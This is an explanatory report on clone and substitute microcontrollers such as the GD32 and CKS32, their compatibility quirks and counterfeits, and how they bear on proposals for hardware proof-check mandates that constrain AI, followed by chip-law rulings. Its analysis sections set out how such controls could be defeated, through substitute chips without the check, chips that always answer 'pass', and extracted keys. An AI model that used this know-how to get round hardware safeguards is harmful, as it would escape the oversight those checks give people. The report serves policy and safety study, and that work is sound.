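# Pin-compatible clone microcontrollers and lawful substitute chips under a proof-check mandate

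## Compatible chips, counterfeits and the proposal for proof-checking hardware

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip. It combines a processor, memory and the circuits that read sensors and switch outputs, and runs a single device such as a motor controller or a drone. Its stored program is called firmware. When one microcontroller becomes popular, other companies often design chips that fit the same circuit boards and run the same firmware, and sell them under their own names. These chips are informally called "clones", but "compatible chips" is more accurate because they need not be copies or fakes.

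Compatible chips matter to AI safety because of a proposal to build safety checks into hardware. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that machines should verify a mathematical proof of safety before running a program or carrying out an action. A law requiring such checks would have to deal with manufacturers who sell an equivalent chip without the verification step, and who may be breaking no other law by doing so.

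### A chip swap in a 3D printer

The Ender 3 Pro is an inexpensive 3D printer from the Chinese company Creality. A microcontroller on its main board reads the temperature sensors and drives the motors and heaters. According to TH3D Studio's *CPUs Swapped Out*, boards of this type had always shipped with the STM32F103 RET6, from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST). Then some boards arrived with a GD32, a compatible chip from the Chinese company GigaDevice. TH3D, which sells printer boards and firmware, obtained one of these boards from a customer and found that its existing firmware "works as-is with no adjustments" (*Creality V4.2.X Boards GD32 CPU Testing Update*, 2022).

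Users of Klipper, another printer firmware, had much the same experience. According to Klipper's configuration notes, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Support for new Creality boards 4.2.2 with GD32F303*, printers shipping in 2022 may contain the GD32F103, and owners should keep the build settings for the ST chip and switch on one extra option. The thread's first poster could not get a computer to connect to the board, and another user began writing new support code, but someone later reported that no changes had been necessary.

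TH3D found that the new boards left a "salmon skin" pattern on the surface of prints, which the ST-based boards had not done. The company had seen the same pattern years earlier with some motor drivers and printer boards, so the microcontroller may not have been the cause. Owners could identify the chip only by looking at it, according to TH3D Studio's *Creality 32 bit boards*.

Creality had also been fitting some boards with another ST chip, the RCT6, which has 256 kilobytes of program memory compared with the RET6's 512. TH3D Studio warned that the RCT6 was not safe to use with current firmware builds. The manufacturer's name was therefore a poor guide to compatibility, since ST's own RCT6 needed different firmware while a rival's chip ran the old firmware unchanged.

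Price and supply are ordinary reasons for factories to make such swaps. In November 2021, an engineer asked on ST's forum whether firmware for an ST chip would run on the GigaDevice equivalent, because the ST part had become scarce (EGonc.5, 2021, *STM32F105RCT6 vs GD32F105RCT6*). Another user replied that most programs would run, but that the engineer would have to check their own.

### Degrees of compatibility

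This kind of swap is possible when the substitute is both pin-compatible and register-compatible with the original. Pin-compatible chips have the same package and the same signal on each pin, so the substitute fits the existing circuit board. Register-compatible chips have the same registers, which are the addresses firmware writes to when it operates the hardware, for example to start a timer or send a byte down a serial line. Because the register addresses and their meanings match, existing firmware runs on the substitute with little or no change.

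A compatible chip need not match the original completely. Anycubic Vyper documentation's *GD32F103 MCU*, written for another make of printer, describes the GigaDevice chip as pin-compatible and "mostly register compatible", with a top clock speed of 108 MHz against 72 MHz for the ST part. The printer's build system still compiles firmware for it under the ST chip's definition. Self-balancing scooters are closer to robotics. Their motor-control boards usually carry an STM32F103 and sometimes a GD32F103, and the open-source project *hoverboard firmware hack foc serial esc* supports both with the same code.

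### Originals, second sources, substitutes and fakes

People who buy and sell chips use "clone", "knockoff" and "fake" loosely, which hides legally important differences. Five kinds of part need separate names.

| Kind of part | Name on the package | Original maker's permission | Fits the board and runs the firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The original maker's | Its own product | Yes |
| Licensed second source | The second maker's | Yes, by contract | Yes |
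| Compatible chip | The second maker's | No | Yes, or nearly |
| Functional substitute | Its own maker's | Makes no difference | Not necessarily |
| Counterfeit | False maker or part number | No | Depends on what is inside |

A functional substitute is any part that does the same job for the user. The term includes compatible chips and much else. For example, TH3D recommended a functional substitute for the whole control board when it advised owners whose prints showed salmon skin to fit a different one.

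A compatible chip becomes a counterfeit when someone prints ST's name on its package instead of the name of the company that made it, even though the silicon is the same. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (Obermaier, Schink and Moczek, 2020) treats "drop-in replacement and counterfeit" microcontrollers as separate groups that compete with ST's chip.

Other sources do not separate clones from fakes. In the ST forum thread *Checking whether my bluepill is real or fake* (2023), Peter Bensch, answering for the company, described the chips on a popular hobby board as "illegally cloned" and then referred to "clones/fakes". TH3D lists chips under "clone/knockoff" even though they are honestly labelled, with "GD32" in their part numbers. Whether an honestly labelled chip is lawful in other respects depends on what its designers copied and how, and courts have decided this case by case.

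### Proof-carrying code and provable contracts

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro heads Beneficial AI Research. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with thinking ability comparable to a human's, and about the more capable systems they expect to follow. They assume that such systems will be expert at breaking into computers and manipulating people, and that malicious people will control some of them. On this view, a safeguard is adequate only if it holds against an adversary smarter than its designers.

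Tegmark and Omohundro think mathematical proof can meet that standard, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, since finding one may require searching an exponentially large number of candidates, while checking is quick and mechanical. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as it does not also write the proof-checker.

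Their scheme rests on three definitions.

- *Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The idea goes back to a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula.
- A *provable contract* uses secure hardware to check compliance with a formal specification before an action goes ahead.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is physical hardware whose operation a provable contract governs. Their examples include a plane that will not fly into buildings and a GPU (the type of processor on which most large AI models run) that will not run anything except proof-carrying code.

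An AI submits a proposed program or action together with a proof, the hardware checks the proof against the specification, and the action happens if and only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow the hardware to check a cryptographic signature instead. This is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it can show that someone trustworthy has already verified the proof. Either step can be called a "proof check".

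The proposal compares its legal requirements to drug approval. Just as a drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new drug, an AI developer would have to show that a potentially harmful system meets agreed safety standards. Enforcement, however, would be automatic, because "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" would have to ensure that their products do not run code without a proof of compliance.

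To show how far proof checks might extend, Tegmark and Omohundro use a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a Center for AI Safety paper, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. They argue that proof checks would block the plan in the design software, the data-centre GPUs, the DNA synthesiser and the drone's control system. They add that chip plants "would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks". This could mean a check on the sale, but elsewhere they demand GPUs that cannot run unproven code, which suggests they mean a check inside the product.

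People disagree about whether anyone can write adequate specifications. Omohundro returned to the proposal in 2024 in *Provably Safe AI*, written with Goldhaber, which listed projects including a provably unpickable mechanical lock. One reader, who had declined to co-author a related paper, replied that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social surroundings, and offered to bet up to $10,000 that projects such as the lock would fail. Omohundro turned down the bet, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would.

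Substitution is a separate problem that would remain even if every specification were perfect. Tegmark and Omohundro write that a device under a provable contract complies because it is physically unable to do otherwise, not from fear of a court. This is true only of hardware that contains the check. Whether a manufacturer includes the check depends on law and commerce, where fear of a court still matters.

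### The accelerator and the controller

A proof check could be built into either of two very different kinds of chip. The first is the AI accelerator, a high-performance chip, such as a data-centre GPU, that trains or runs large AI models. A check there stops the program. Goldhaber and Omohundro picture a future in which GPUs execute only constrained models and governments enforce treaties through hardware. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has described accelerators on which a governance authority could prevent certain computations from running. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, a paper by Dalrymple and Nora Ammann for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues to users as well as regulators that hardware could verify that an AI system is secure and does what its makers claim, without intrusive government oversight.

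The second place for a check is the microcontroller inside a machine that acts on the world. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Study on Hardware Attacks against Microcontrollers* notes that these chips are common in robotics, medical devices, aerospace and cars. A check there can stop a motor from turning or a synthesiser from assembling a sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal covers both places, naming drones, robots and DNA synthesisers alongside GPUs. Compatible microcontrollers matter mainly for the second.

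The phrase "sufficiently powerful hardware" is a poor fit for machine controllers, and Tegmark and Omohundro attach no number to it. If power means computing speed, the phrase covers accelerators but leaves out nearly every microcontroller. The chip in the Creality printer, for example, runs at 72 MHz and has 64 kilobytes of working memory. Such a chip could more plausibly verify a signature than a long proof. The danger of a drone or a DNA synthesiser depends on what the machine can do, so a law meant to cover its controller would need a test based on the machine's function.

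Two years after the original paper, the controller had become more important to the argument. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro concedes that people with free access to untracked computers and GPUs can run and modify any model they like. But harm generally comes from what a model does in the physical and social world, so Omohundro would place requirements there. Drone and robot companies could prevent any AI without a reliable record of its origin and changes from controlling their machines. Cloud providers could create such records, and online platforms could require them before accepting a model or its output. Provable contracts would go further and control an AI's access to hardware and networks.

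This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to trust the accelerator. An AI on unknown hardware in a hostile country can submit a proof, and the receiving device can check it. But Omohundro accepts that "the hardware that checks and uses those results must still be secure", and that security is much harder to achieve in devices that an adversary physically possesses. A data centre has guards and fences, whereas anyone who buys a drone can open it and change the chip.

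### What a compatible chip can leave out

A compatible chip must work on existing boards with existing firmware. Its designers therefore have to reproduce the package, the pin signals and the registers that firmware uses, but reproducing anything else is optional.

Suppose the maker of a popular microcontroller added a proof check for use in drones. The natural place for it would be the chip's start-up routine, which would verify a signature on the firmware before running it. Approved firmware would run just as before and would never call the check itself. If a rival sold a compatible chip without that routine, the same firmware would behave identically on it.

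The buyer's usual test would not reveal the difference. EGonc.5 was advised to try the program on the new chip, but a properly signed program would run on both chips. Only a program with a missing or invalid signature would distinguish them, and few owners have any reason to load one. Those who did might even prefer the substitute, since it would also run programs the original rejects. Unlike the salmon skin that Creality's customers could see on their prints, a missing proof check has no visible effect in normal use.

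The original maker could write firmware that calls the check and waits for an answer. A rival could then build a chip that always answers "pass", which would cost less than building one that checks anything. Attestation is harder to imitate because a chip must prove cryptographically to another device that it is a particular approved kind of chip, usually with a secret key that a rival does not have. But attestation would also shut out every chip without a key, including a lawful one whose maker had built in a genuine check.

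To counter attacks on hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro call for sensors that detect tampering and erase a chip's keys, protected manufacturing, records of where a chip has been since it left the factory, and designs that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws. One such flaw is a concealed capacitor that a rare instruction slowly charges until the charge opens a back door. These measures mostly target people who corrupt a chip that was supposed to comply. A rival that openly sells a different chip has not tampered with anything, and a record of that chip's origin would keep it out of a drone only if someone had a duty to check the record and reject the chip.

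Old stock raises the same problem. Every microcontroller made before a mandate would lack the check, including the original manufacturer's, and an older version of the original chip is about as compatible as a substitute can be. Omohundro expects a challenging period in which systems not designed for verification remain in use and open to attack.

Measures against counterfeits do not keep out lawful substitute chips that lack the proof check. They either detect chips that don't match their labels or keep buyers to trusted channels, as ST does when it recommends known distributors. A GD32 sold as a GD32 is correctly labelled, and GigaDevice can have trusted distributors too. To keep such a chip out of a drone, a legislature would have to make the lack of a proof check an offence, then decide whether to hold the chipmaker, the factory that chose the part or the seller of the finished machine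 responsible.

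## The GD32 and other replacements for the STM32F103

GigaDevice, whose chip turned up in the Creality printers, is a Beijing company listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Most of its income comes from memory chips, but according to its *2025 Annual Report* it also sold 500.3 million microcontrollers in 2025, up from 409.3 million in 2024. Their average price fell from RMB 4.13 to RMB 3.82, a little over half a US dollar. The company attributed the fall to lower prices it offered to gain market share.

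These totals cover more than 700 models, some of which cannot run ST firmware at all, so sales of the GD32F103 are lower. GigaDevice's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which ranked the company seventh in the world in 2025 among makers of general-purpose 32-bit microcontrollers, excluding smart-card chips, with a share of about 1.7%. Its microcontroller revenue in the first half of 2026 was 49% higher than a year earlier, and industrial customers contributed the largest part. New models included a series for motor control in washing machines and heat pumps, and the 2025 launches included chips for industrial and humanoid robots. GigaDevice therefore already supplies the kind of controller that a proof-check mandate for machines would have to cover.

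### Shared pins, registers and processor core

The STM32F103 uses the Cortex-M3, a processor core designed by Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to chipmakers. GigaDevice uses the same core. Arm Keil's *GD32F103ZE*, a page on Arm's site for programming tools, lists the chip as a Cortex-M3 device, and GigaDevice's annual report includes "licensed IPs", or design blocks licensed from other companies, among its costs. Neither document is a licence for this particular chip, but Arm would have little reason to support an unlicensed copy of its processor.

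Compiled firmware consists of instructions for one type of processor, so the shared core lets the same file run on either chip without translation. ST chose the peripherals around the core, such as timers, serial ports and converters that turn voltages into numbers. A rival has to design circuits that do the same jobs and respond at the same register addresses. ST gives these addresses in its reference manual so that customers can write firmware. Any code the rival copies raises a separate copyright question.

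The electronics blog smdprutser compared the two chips and described almost all the registers and peripherals as the same to a programmer. For side-by-side tests, its author designed a small board for 48-pin ST chips and built two copies, one with each maker's part. Pin compatibility means only that both chips fit the same board, and both soldered equally well.

Chips with similar part numbers can have different registers. Another hobbyist blog, BlaatSchaap, compared "F103" parts from seven makers, mostly from their documentation, and found that the MM32F103, from the Chinese company MindMotion, has different registers for setting the clock. Firmware for the ST chip would need changes to run on the MM32F103.

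### Two dies and a faster clock

The GD32F103 differs internally from the STM32F103. Zeptobars, a site that publishes photographs of opened chips, showed in *GD32F103CBT6* (2016) that the package holds two dies (pieces of silicon), where microcontrollers normally have one. The larger die, about 2.9 by 3.0 millimetres, carries the processor and peripherals. The smaller one is flash memory, which keeps the firmware when the power is off. GigaDevice was already an established maker of flash chips when it started making microcontrollers.

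Flash on a separate die is slow to read, so GigaDevice's designers gave the larger die 128 kilobytes of fast working memory that the user's program cannot see. Zeptobars concluded that this memory holds a copy of the firmware, which the processor reads instead of the flash. In an ordinary microcontroller, a fast processor has to pause while it waits for the flash, and engineers call these pauses wait states. GigaDevice's product page, *GD32F1 Series*, advertises flash access with zero wait states at the chip's top speed of 108 MHz, which is 50% higher than that of ST's chip.

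The arrangement is also economical because GigaDevice can pair one processor die with different flash dies to make many models, with up to about 3 megabytes of flash. Zeptobars suggested that GigaDevice might also save on Arm's fees if Arm charges for each die design, but did not know whether it does.

Zeptobars expected the GD32 to start more slowly than ST's chip because it must make the copy before it can run the program from it, though Zeptobars inferred this from the photographs and did not measure it. It also expected the GD32 to use more power when idle. None of this matters for most firmware, but a program that times a delay by counting its own instructions will end the delay early on a chip that executes them faster.

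Speed can also depend on where the code sits in memory. *GD32F103ZKT6替换STM32F103调试手记* (debugging notes on the replacement; kqh11a, 2022) describes moving an STM32F103 program to one of the largest GD32F103 models. The engineer treated the first 256 kilobytes of flash as the fast region and rearranged the program to put the code handling serial-port interrupts there. ST's chip has no such division, so the original firmware would not have allowed for it.

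### Where the replacements behave differently

Supply voltage is the simplest documented difference. According to GigaDevice's *GD32F10x Hardware Development Guide* (2024), the GD32 needs between 2.6 and 3.6 volts and typically stays in reset until the supply reaches about 2.4 volts. ST rates the STM32F103 down to 2.0 volts. A battery-powered board that starts at 2.2 volts with the ST chip would therefore not start with the GD32.

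China Key System & Integrated Circuit (中科芯), which makes a replacement called the CKS32F103, has published a list of seven incompatibilities, *CKS32F103C8（B）不兼容项列表*. One concerns BOOT0, a pin that the chip reads at reset to decide whether to run the stored firmware or start in another mode, such as the one for loading new firmware. The CKS32 has a built-in resistor of about 40 kilohms that pulls this pin towards zero volts, to save customers the cost of adding one.

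A board designed for ST's chip may pull BOOT0 the other way, towards 3.3 volts, through its own resistor. The two resistors then divide the voltage. With a 100-kilohm resistor on the board, the pin sits at 3.3 × 40 / (100 + 40), or about 0.9 volts, which is too low to register as "high", so the board cannot enter loading mode. With 10 kilohms, the pin sits at 3.3 × 40 / (10 + 40), or about 2.6 volts, which is high enough. The maker recommends 10 kilohms and advises against anything above 15.

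Another entry covers addresses that have no hardware behind them. When firmware reads or writes such an address, ST's chip ignores the operation and continues without an error, but the CKS32 raises a "hard fault", an error that normally stops the program. A product whose firmware contains a mistake that was harmless on ST's chip could therefore crash after the swap.

Evidence about I2C, a two-wire connection between a microcontroller and sensors or other small chips, comes mostly from users. In BlaatSchaap's tests, the same I2C program worked on the CKS32 and two other replacements but failed on the GD32F103 and on the HK32F103, made by the Chinese company Hangshun. The blogger had connected many devices at once, which may have put the wiring outside the I2C specification, and planned to repeat the tests with one device at a time. A user in the forum thread *GigaDevice chips support* reported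 that STM32F103 firmware did not work with I2C on the GD32F103. Given the two reports, I2C probably does behave differently on the GD32F103 than on the STM32F103, but the cause is not clear from either.

Sometimes a program fails entirely on a replacement chip. Müller (2019), in *gnuk with GD32F103*, described building a USB security key that ran the open-source firmware Gnuk on an ST chip. The same firmware file did not work on a GD32F103, and neither did a version adapted from the settings for another key, the FST-01SZ. The FST-01SZ already used a GD32F103, so the chip could run Gnuk once someone had adapted the software to the board.

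Stm32World's wiki page *Stm32Dev* describes a more controlled test on a newer and faster family. Its author ordered two batches of one board, identical except that the second had GigaDevice's GD32F405 in place of ST's STM32F405. On the GigaDevice board, a timer set to 5 kHz ran at exactly that frequency, and a program that generated two audio tones ran correctly. But the board would not appear on a computer as a USB device ready to receive firmware, and the author concluded that the chip did not support this way of loading it.

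Several of these differences arise when a chip powers up, chooses a start-up mode or receives new firmware. Factories and repairers notice these faults, but the owner of a finished product may never encounter them. A start-up firmware check would be in the same part of the chip, where replacement makers have already deviated from the original without losing customers.

### Six chips from four makers

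It is hard to tell from a replacement's behaviour how its maker matched the original. The maker could have copied ST's silicon layer by layer, obtained stolen design files, or built a new chip from the published manuals. In 2020, Obermaier and colleagues compared an STM32F103 with five replacements from three Chinese companies to distinguish these possibilities. The makers sell such parts openly. At an electronics fair in Germany, a GigaDevice representative had asked the researchers whether they used any ST chips that the company could replace.

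They dissolved the packages in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the dies, read the revision number of each processor core, and compared the bootloaders byte by byte. A bootloader is a small program that the manufacturer stores permanently in the chip, mainly to load new firmware.

| Chip | Maker | Processor core | Size of dies (mm) | Bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F103 | ST | Cortex-M3, revision 1 | 3.3 × 3.3 | ST's own |
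| APM32F103 | Apex Microelectronics | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | 3.0 × 2.6 | Over 97% identical to ST's |
| CKS32F103 | China Key System | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | 2.7 × 2.6 | Over 97% identical to ST's |
| GD32F103 | GigaDevice | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | 3.0 × 3.0 and 1.5 × 1.0 | GigaDevice's own |
| GD32F130 | GigaDevice | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | 2.4 × 2.3 and 1.5 × 1.0 | GigaDevice's own |
| GD32VF103 | GigaDevice | RISC-V | 3.1 × 3.2 and 1.5 × 0.8 | GigaDevice's own |

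Two of the five are not strictly compatible. The GD32F130 has no exact ST counterpart. The GD32VF103 uses RISC-V, an open processor design with a different instruction set, so firmware compiled for ST's chip must be recompiled before it can run on it.

The photographs showed six visibly different layouts, and the processor revisions were further evidence that the four Arm-based replacements were not layer-by-layer copies of ST's chip. A copy would have contained the Cortex-M3 revision that ST licensed, but all four reported a later one. Because a chip can report a false number, the researchers also tested for a known fault of the earlier revision and for two extra bits that the later revision has in a particular register. The fault was absent and the bits were present, which confirmed the reported revision.

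They concluded that every replacement was a separate design and probably did not rely on stolen design data. They could not be certain about the data because photographs can show that a layout is new but not which documents its designers had. The finding that the designs are separate still matters legally because US law protects a chip's layout, as a mask work, separately from the code stored in it.

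Although the makers of the APM32 and CKS32 designed new silicon, the bootloaders in the chips' permanent memory contained the same instructions as ST's and differed only in a few data values, such as serial numbers. BlaatSchaap independently extracted the same area of memory and found that the CKS32's copy matched ST's except for the serial number, while the APM32's had one extra block of data. GigaDevice wrote its own bootloader.

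BlaatSchaap also noticed that most of the replacements add something ST's part lacks, such as a higher clock speed, a second USB controller or a unit for decimal arithmetic. The blogger guessed that makers do this for legal reasons, so they can say the chip is not a clone. They may simply do it because extra features help to sell a chip.

### Relabelled CKS32 chips

While buying samples, Obermaier and colleagues saw that some vendors were selling the STM32F103 far below its usual price, so they ordered a batch. The packages carried ST's part number. When they connected a debugger, a tool for loading and inspecting firmware, it warned that the chip's identification code was unexpected. They could make out the letters CKS beneath the false marking when they tilted the package under strong light.

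China Key System's chip was thus on sale in 2020 both under its own name, as a compatible chip, and under ST's name, as a counterfeit. Anyone between the factory and the vendor could have changed the label.

The warning that exposed the fake chips would also appear for honestly labeled substitutes. China Key System warns customers in its list of incompatibilities that some programming tools will reject the CKS32 with an identification error, because its newer core reports a different number. Such electronic tests, like the genuineness check in some of ST's own tools, detect chips that ST did not make, but someone must also read the package to tell whether a chip is falsely labeled.

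Software can often identify the manufacturer too. The blogger BlaatSchaap found that the GD32F103's identification table lists GigaDevice as the maker, while the APM32 and CKS32 tables list only the Arm core. BlaatSchaap could still recognise the APM32 by trying to switch on its extra arithmetic unit. A checksum of the bootloader's first kilobyte can identify chips whose makers wrote their own bootloader, but not the APM32 or CKS32, whose first kilobyte matches ST's. A product's firmware could run tests like these at every startup, although a rival could design its next chip to pass them.

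### Readout protection and what it suggests about omitted checks

The 2020 paper was mainly about readout protection, a security feature built into all six chips that stops someone with a debugger from copying the firmware out of a finished product. Product manufacturers value it because a competitor with the firmware can build the same product without paying to develop it. They turn it on by changing a setting stored on the chip.

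The protection appeared to work in normal use. When the researchers enabled it on each of the six chips, restarted the power and tried to read the firmware directly, every attempt failed. But each chip implemented the protection differently, and all six, including ST's original, had weaknesses that allowed the researchers to extract the entire firmware with cheap equipment and no specialised laboratory. The GD32F130's additional, stricter level of protection also failed.

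The researchers demonstrated two weaknesses in ST's chip and found both in the APM32, even though it is a separate design. They found three others in the GD32F103. They warned that each chip might have more weaknesses than they had confirmed. They found some of the flaws within hours, without any internal documents, and thought a basic security review before production would probably have caught most of them. Fixing the flaws requires new silicon, so chips already in products will keep them. Researchers have since reported ways around readout protection in other GD32 families.

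Readout protection is the closest thing these chips have to a proof check. It is a security function of the original that doesn't affect ordinary operation, so rivals could have left it out, but all three included it. On its face, this is encouraging for a proof-check mandate, because it suggests that makers of compatible chips copy security features too.

This comparison is probably too favorable. Readout protection serves the chip's buyers, who would complain if it were missing, but a proof check restrains them, so a maker that left it out would lose few sales and might gain some. Saving a few cents per chip would also be noticeable at GigaDevice's average price.

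The test results raise a second difficulty, the quality of the protection. An inspector who enabled readout protection on each of the six chips and then tried to read the firmware in the ordinary way would have passed them all. A mandate that required only that a chip have a proof check, or that it reject an unsigned sample program, could let weak checks through in the same way. Requiring a substitute to be as secure as the original would not have helped, since the original failed too. The law would have to set its own standard and require someone to attack samples of every chip, including the best-known one.

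### Analysis: a motor controller that must check a proof

Suppose a law requires the controllers of industrial robot arms to run only motion programs with a proof that the arm will stay within set limits on speed and force. To enforce this, the controller verifies a signature from an approved body that has checked the proof. A robot company designs its arm around a popular microcontroller with this signature check built in. The factory that makes the circuit boards later switches to a cheaper chip with the same pins and registers but no check. Nobody changes the board or the firmware, which includes the motion program. Whether the arm still moves depends on where the original chip's designers put the check.

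When the check is in the start-up code, a routine in the original chip's permanent memory verifies the firmware's signature each time the chip powers up. If the signature is valid, the routine passes control to the firmware. Otherwise the chip stops. The firmware plays no part in the check and has no instructions that depend on it. On the compatible chip, the processor begins executing the firmware without a check, as the GD32F103 does today, and the signature is a few hundred bytes of data that nothing reads. The arm works as before, but it would also work with an unsigned program, including one that ignored the limits.

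The makers of the APM32 and CKS32 copied the original chip's permanent bootloader code, so they might copy the check along with it, provided that their silicon also had the circuits the check relies on. GigaDevice wrote its own bootloader and would include the check only if it decided to, so its chip could lack this safety feature even if the chips with copied code had it.

**The check can be in a function that the firmware calls.** Before it powers the motors, the firmware writes the location of the motion program to a special register, then waits for the hardware to set a "valid" bit in another register before continuing. A compatible chip without that hardware has no registers at those addresses. If the chip ignores reads and writes to empty addresses, as ST's does, the bit would never be set and the firmware would wait forever. If it behaves like the CKS32, it would stop with a hard fault.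 Either way, the arm wouldn't move, and the factory would discover the problem the first time it tested a board.

But the factory would discover it as a compatibility fault, which its supplier would have a commercial reason to fix. The cheapest fix is a circuit that always sets the "valid" bit. The arm then moves again, and the firmware cannot detect that nothing was checked. The robot company could get the same result by deleting the request from its own firmware. A check called by firmware therefore catches a careless substitution but gives little protection against a deliberate one.

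In the third design, the motors draw power through a separate safety module. At start-up, the module sends the microcontroller a random number. The original chip checks the motion program, combines the result with the random number, and signs both with a secret key that its maker stored in it. The module releases power only if the signature is correct. This process is called attestation. A compatible chip without the key cannot produce the signature, so the arm does not move.

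| Where the check is | Chip with no check | Chip that always answers "pass" | Rival chip with its own working check but no accepted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | Arm moves | Arm moves | Arm moves if the program is properly signed |
| Function called by firmware | Arm does not move | Arm moves | Arm moves if the program is properly signed |
| Demand from outside device | Arm does not move | Arm does not move | Arm does not move |

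The first two rows assume that the rival's working check accepts the same signatures as the original's, and the second row also assumes that it uses the same registers. The last row assumes that the safety module stays in place and that the secret key stays secret, neither of which is certain. A factory willing to replace the microcontroller may be willing to replace the module too, and the law would then have to cover both.

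The 2020 tests recovered everything in the program memory of all six chips, which would have included any key stored there. If the maker had put the same key in every chip, a rival could extract it once and copy it into millions of its own chips. Giving each chip a different key would limit the damage. The safety module could then reject a key that turned up too often, but only if it had access to data on which keys were in use elsewhere. Microcontrollers with specially protected key storage exist, and a mandate built on attestation would in practice have to require something similar.

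Arms designed before the mandate have firmware that makes no request and motors with no safety module, so a factory could keep making them with unchecked chips unless the law also covered new copies of old designs.

The right-hand column of the table matters most to a lawful rival. Someone would have to decide which keys the safety module accepts. If the original maker decided, it could use a safety rule to exclude a competitor whose chip complied with that rule.

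## Court rulings on compatible chips

No general legal rule stops a company from making a chip that does the same job as a competitor's. A maker of compatible chips breaks the law by taking something specific from the original, such as a patented invention, a piece of code, a layout or a name.

Five rulings between 1989 and 2014, three from the United States and two from China, show how courts decide whether a chipmaker has copied too much from another company. Two of the defendants won and three lost. One case is about microcontrollers, and the others raise questions that also apply to the GD32 and its rivals, though none concerns a chip compatible with the STM32.

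### Patents, copyright, layouts and names

Several rights can apply to the same chip, each covering a different part of it.

| Right | What it protects | What a competitor may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | An invention, as the patent's claims define it | Build a chip that lacks at least one element of each claim |
| Copyright | The particular form of code and manuals | Write its own code and manuals for the same functions |
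| Mask-work right | The layout of the chip's layers | Study the layout and draw an original one |
| Trademark | The maker's name and logo | Sell the chip under its own name |

Trademark law deals with counterfeits, such as the relabelled CKS32 chips, and has little to say about honestly labelled ones.

A patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the elements of the invention. A product infringes a claim only if it contains every element listed. Judge Pauline Newman wrote in the appeal ruling in *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc.* (1992), a dispute between two American chipmakers, that the trial judge had given the jury this rule. US courts also treat a close equivalent of an element as the element itself, so a trivial change does not avoid infringement.

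A company can usually design a processor to run another company's instructions without legal trouble, according to the electronics magazine EEJournal. But some imitators of Arm and MIPS processors failed because they followed the original's patented circuitry too closely. A maker that licenses its core from Arm, as GigaDevice appears to do, avoids that risk for the core but not for the circuits around it.

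### The mask-work statute

Congress created the mask-work right in 1984 because patents and copyright gave chip layouts little protection. Few layouts are inventive enough to patent, and the Copyright Office had refused to register chip patterns because applicants had not shown that they had any artistic element separate from their function. Chipmakers wanted protection because, by 1983, an advanced chip could cost $40 million to $50 million to design, but a competitor could copy it in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000, according to figures collected by Kasch (1993) in *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*.

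The U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products* contains the text of the law. Under section 905, only the owner of a mask work may reproduce it, or import or distribute chips that contain it. These rights last ten years from registration or the first commercial sale, plus the rest of that calendar year. An owner who does not apply for registration within two years of the first commercial sale loses them.

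Section 902(c) excludes from mask-work protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the chip embodies it. The owner therefore cannot claim each pin's function or a timer's address. These features make a chip compatible, and a competitor can reproduce them with a different layout.

Section 906 also permits some copying of the layout itself. Anyone may reproduce a mask work solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas and circuits in it. Engineers may therefore dissolve a rival's chip layer by layer, photograph it and redraw the whole design. They may then use what they learn in an original mask work and sell the resulting chips.

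Congress understood that this exception would help makers of compatible chips. Industry representatives told the Senate that reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works, was an accepted and fair practice. They said it led to improved chips with the same "form, fit, and function" as the original.

A reverse-engineered layout can be hard to tell from a copied one. Congress explained in a memorandum, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Conference Report on the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984*, that a new layout may resemble the original in part if it is not "substantially identical" and designing it took "significant toil and investment". Congress expected honest engineers to leave a "paper trail" of circuit diagrams, trial layouts and computer simulations. An Intel executive had told the Senate that a pirate would have no such papers.

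Kasch reads this as a two-level test. If the defendant proves genuine reverse engineering, the owner wins only by showing that the new layout is substantially identical to the old one. Otherwise, the owner only has to show that the layouts are substantially similar, which is easier. The higher bar for the owner makes sense for compatible chips because two designs with the same pins and functions will often look alike.

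This statute would probably be of little use to ST against the replacements for the STM32F103. Their layouts visibly differ from the original, and ST introduced the chip in 2007, so any US protection for its original layout would have ended at the close of 2017. Copyright lasts much longer, so the copied bootloaders in the APM32 and CKS32 are more exposed to legal claims than the chip layouts are.

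Section 906 of the statute allows copying for analysis, so an inspector could photograph and redraw a chip's circuits to look for a missing proof check without infringing the maker's mask-work right. The statute also treats importing or distributing a finished product as importing or distributing the chips inside it, so an importer of robot arms can be liable for an infringing chip that another company chose. However, a buyer who did not know of the infringement owes nothing for units imported or distributed before learning of it, and only a reasonable royalty on later units. A legislature drafting a proof-check mandate could similarly make sellers of finished machines responsible for the chips inside them.

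### Intel, NEC and the clean-room microcode

The longest American dispute concerned the Intel 8086 and a cheaper version, the 8088, the processor in the first IBM PC. Customers wanted more than one supplier, so Intel licensed other companies to make the chips. William Ingram, the first judge in the case, found in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1986) that there were twelve licensees.

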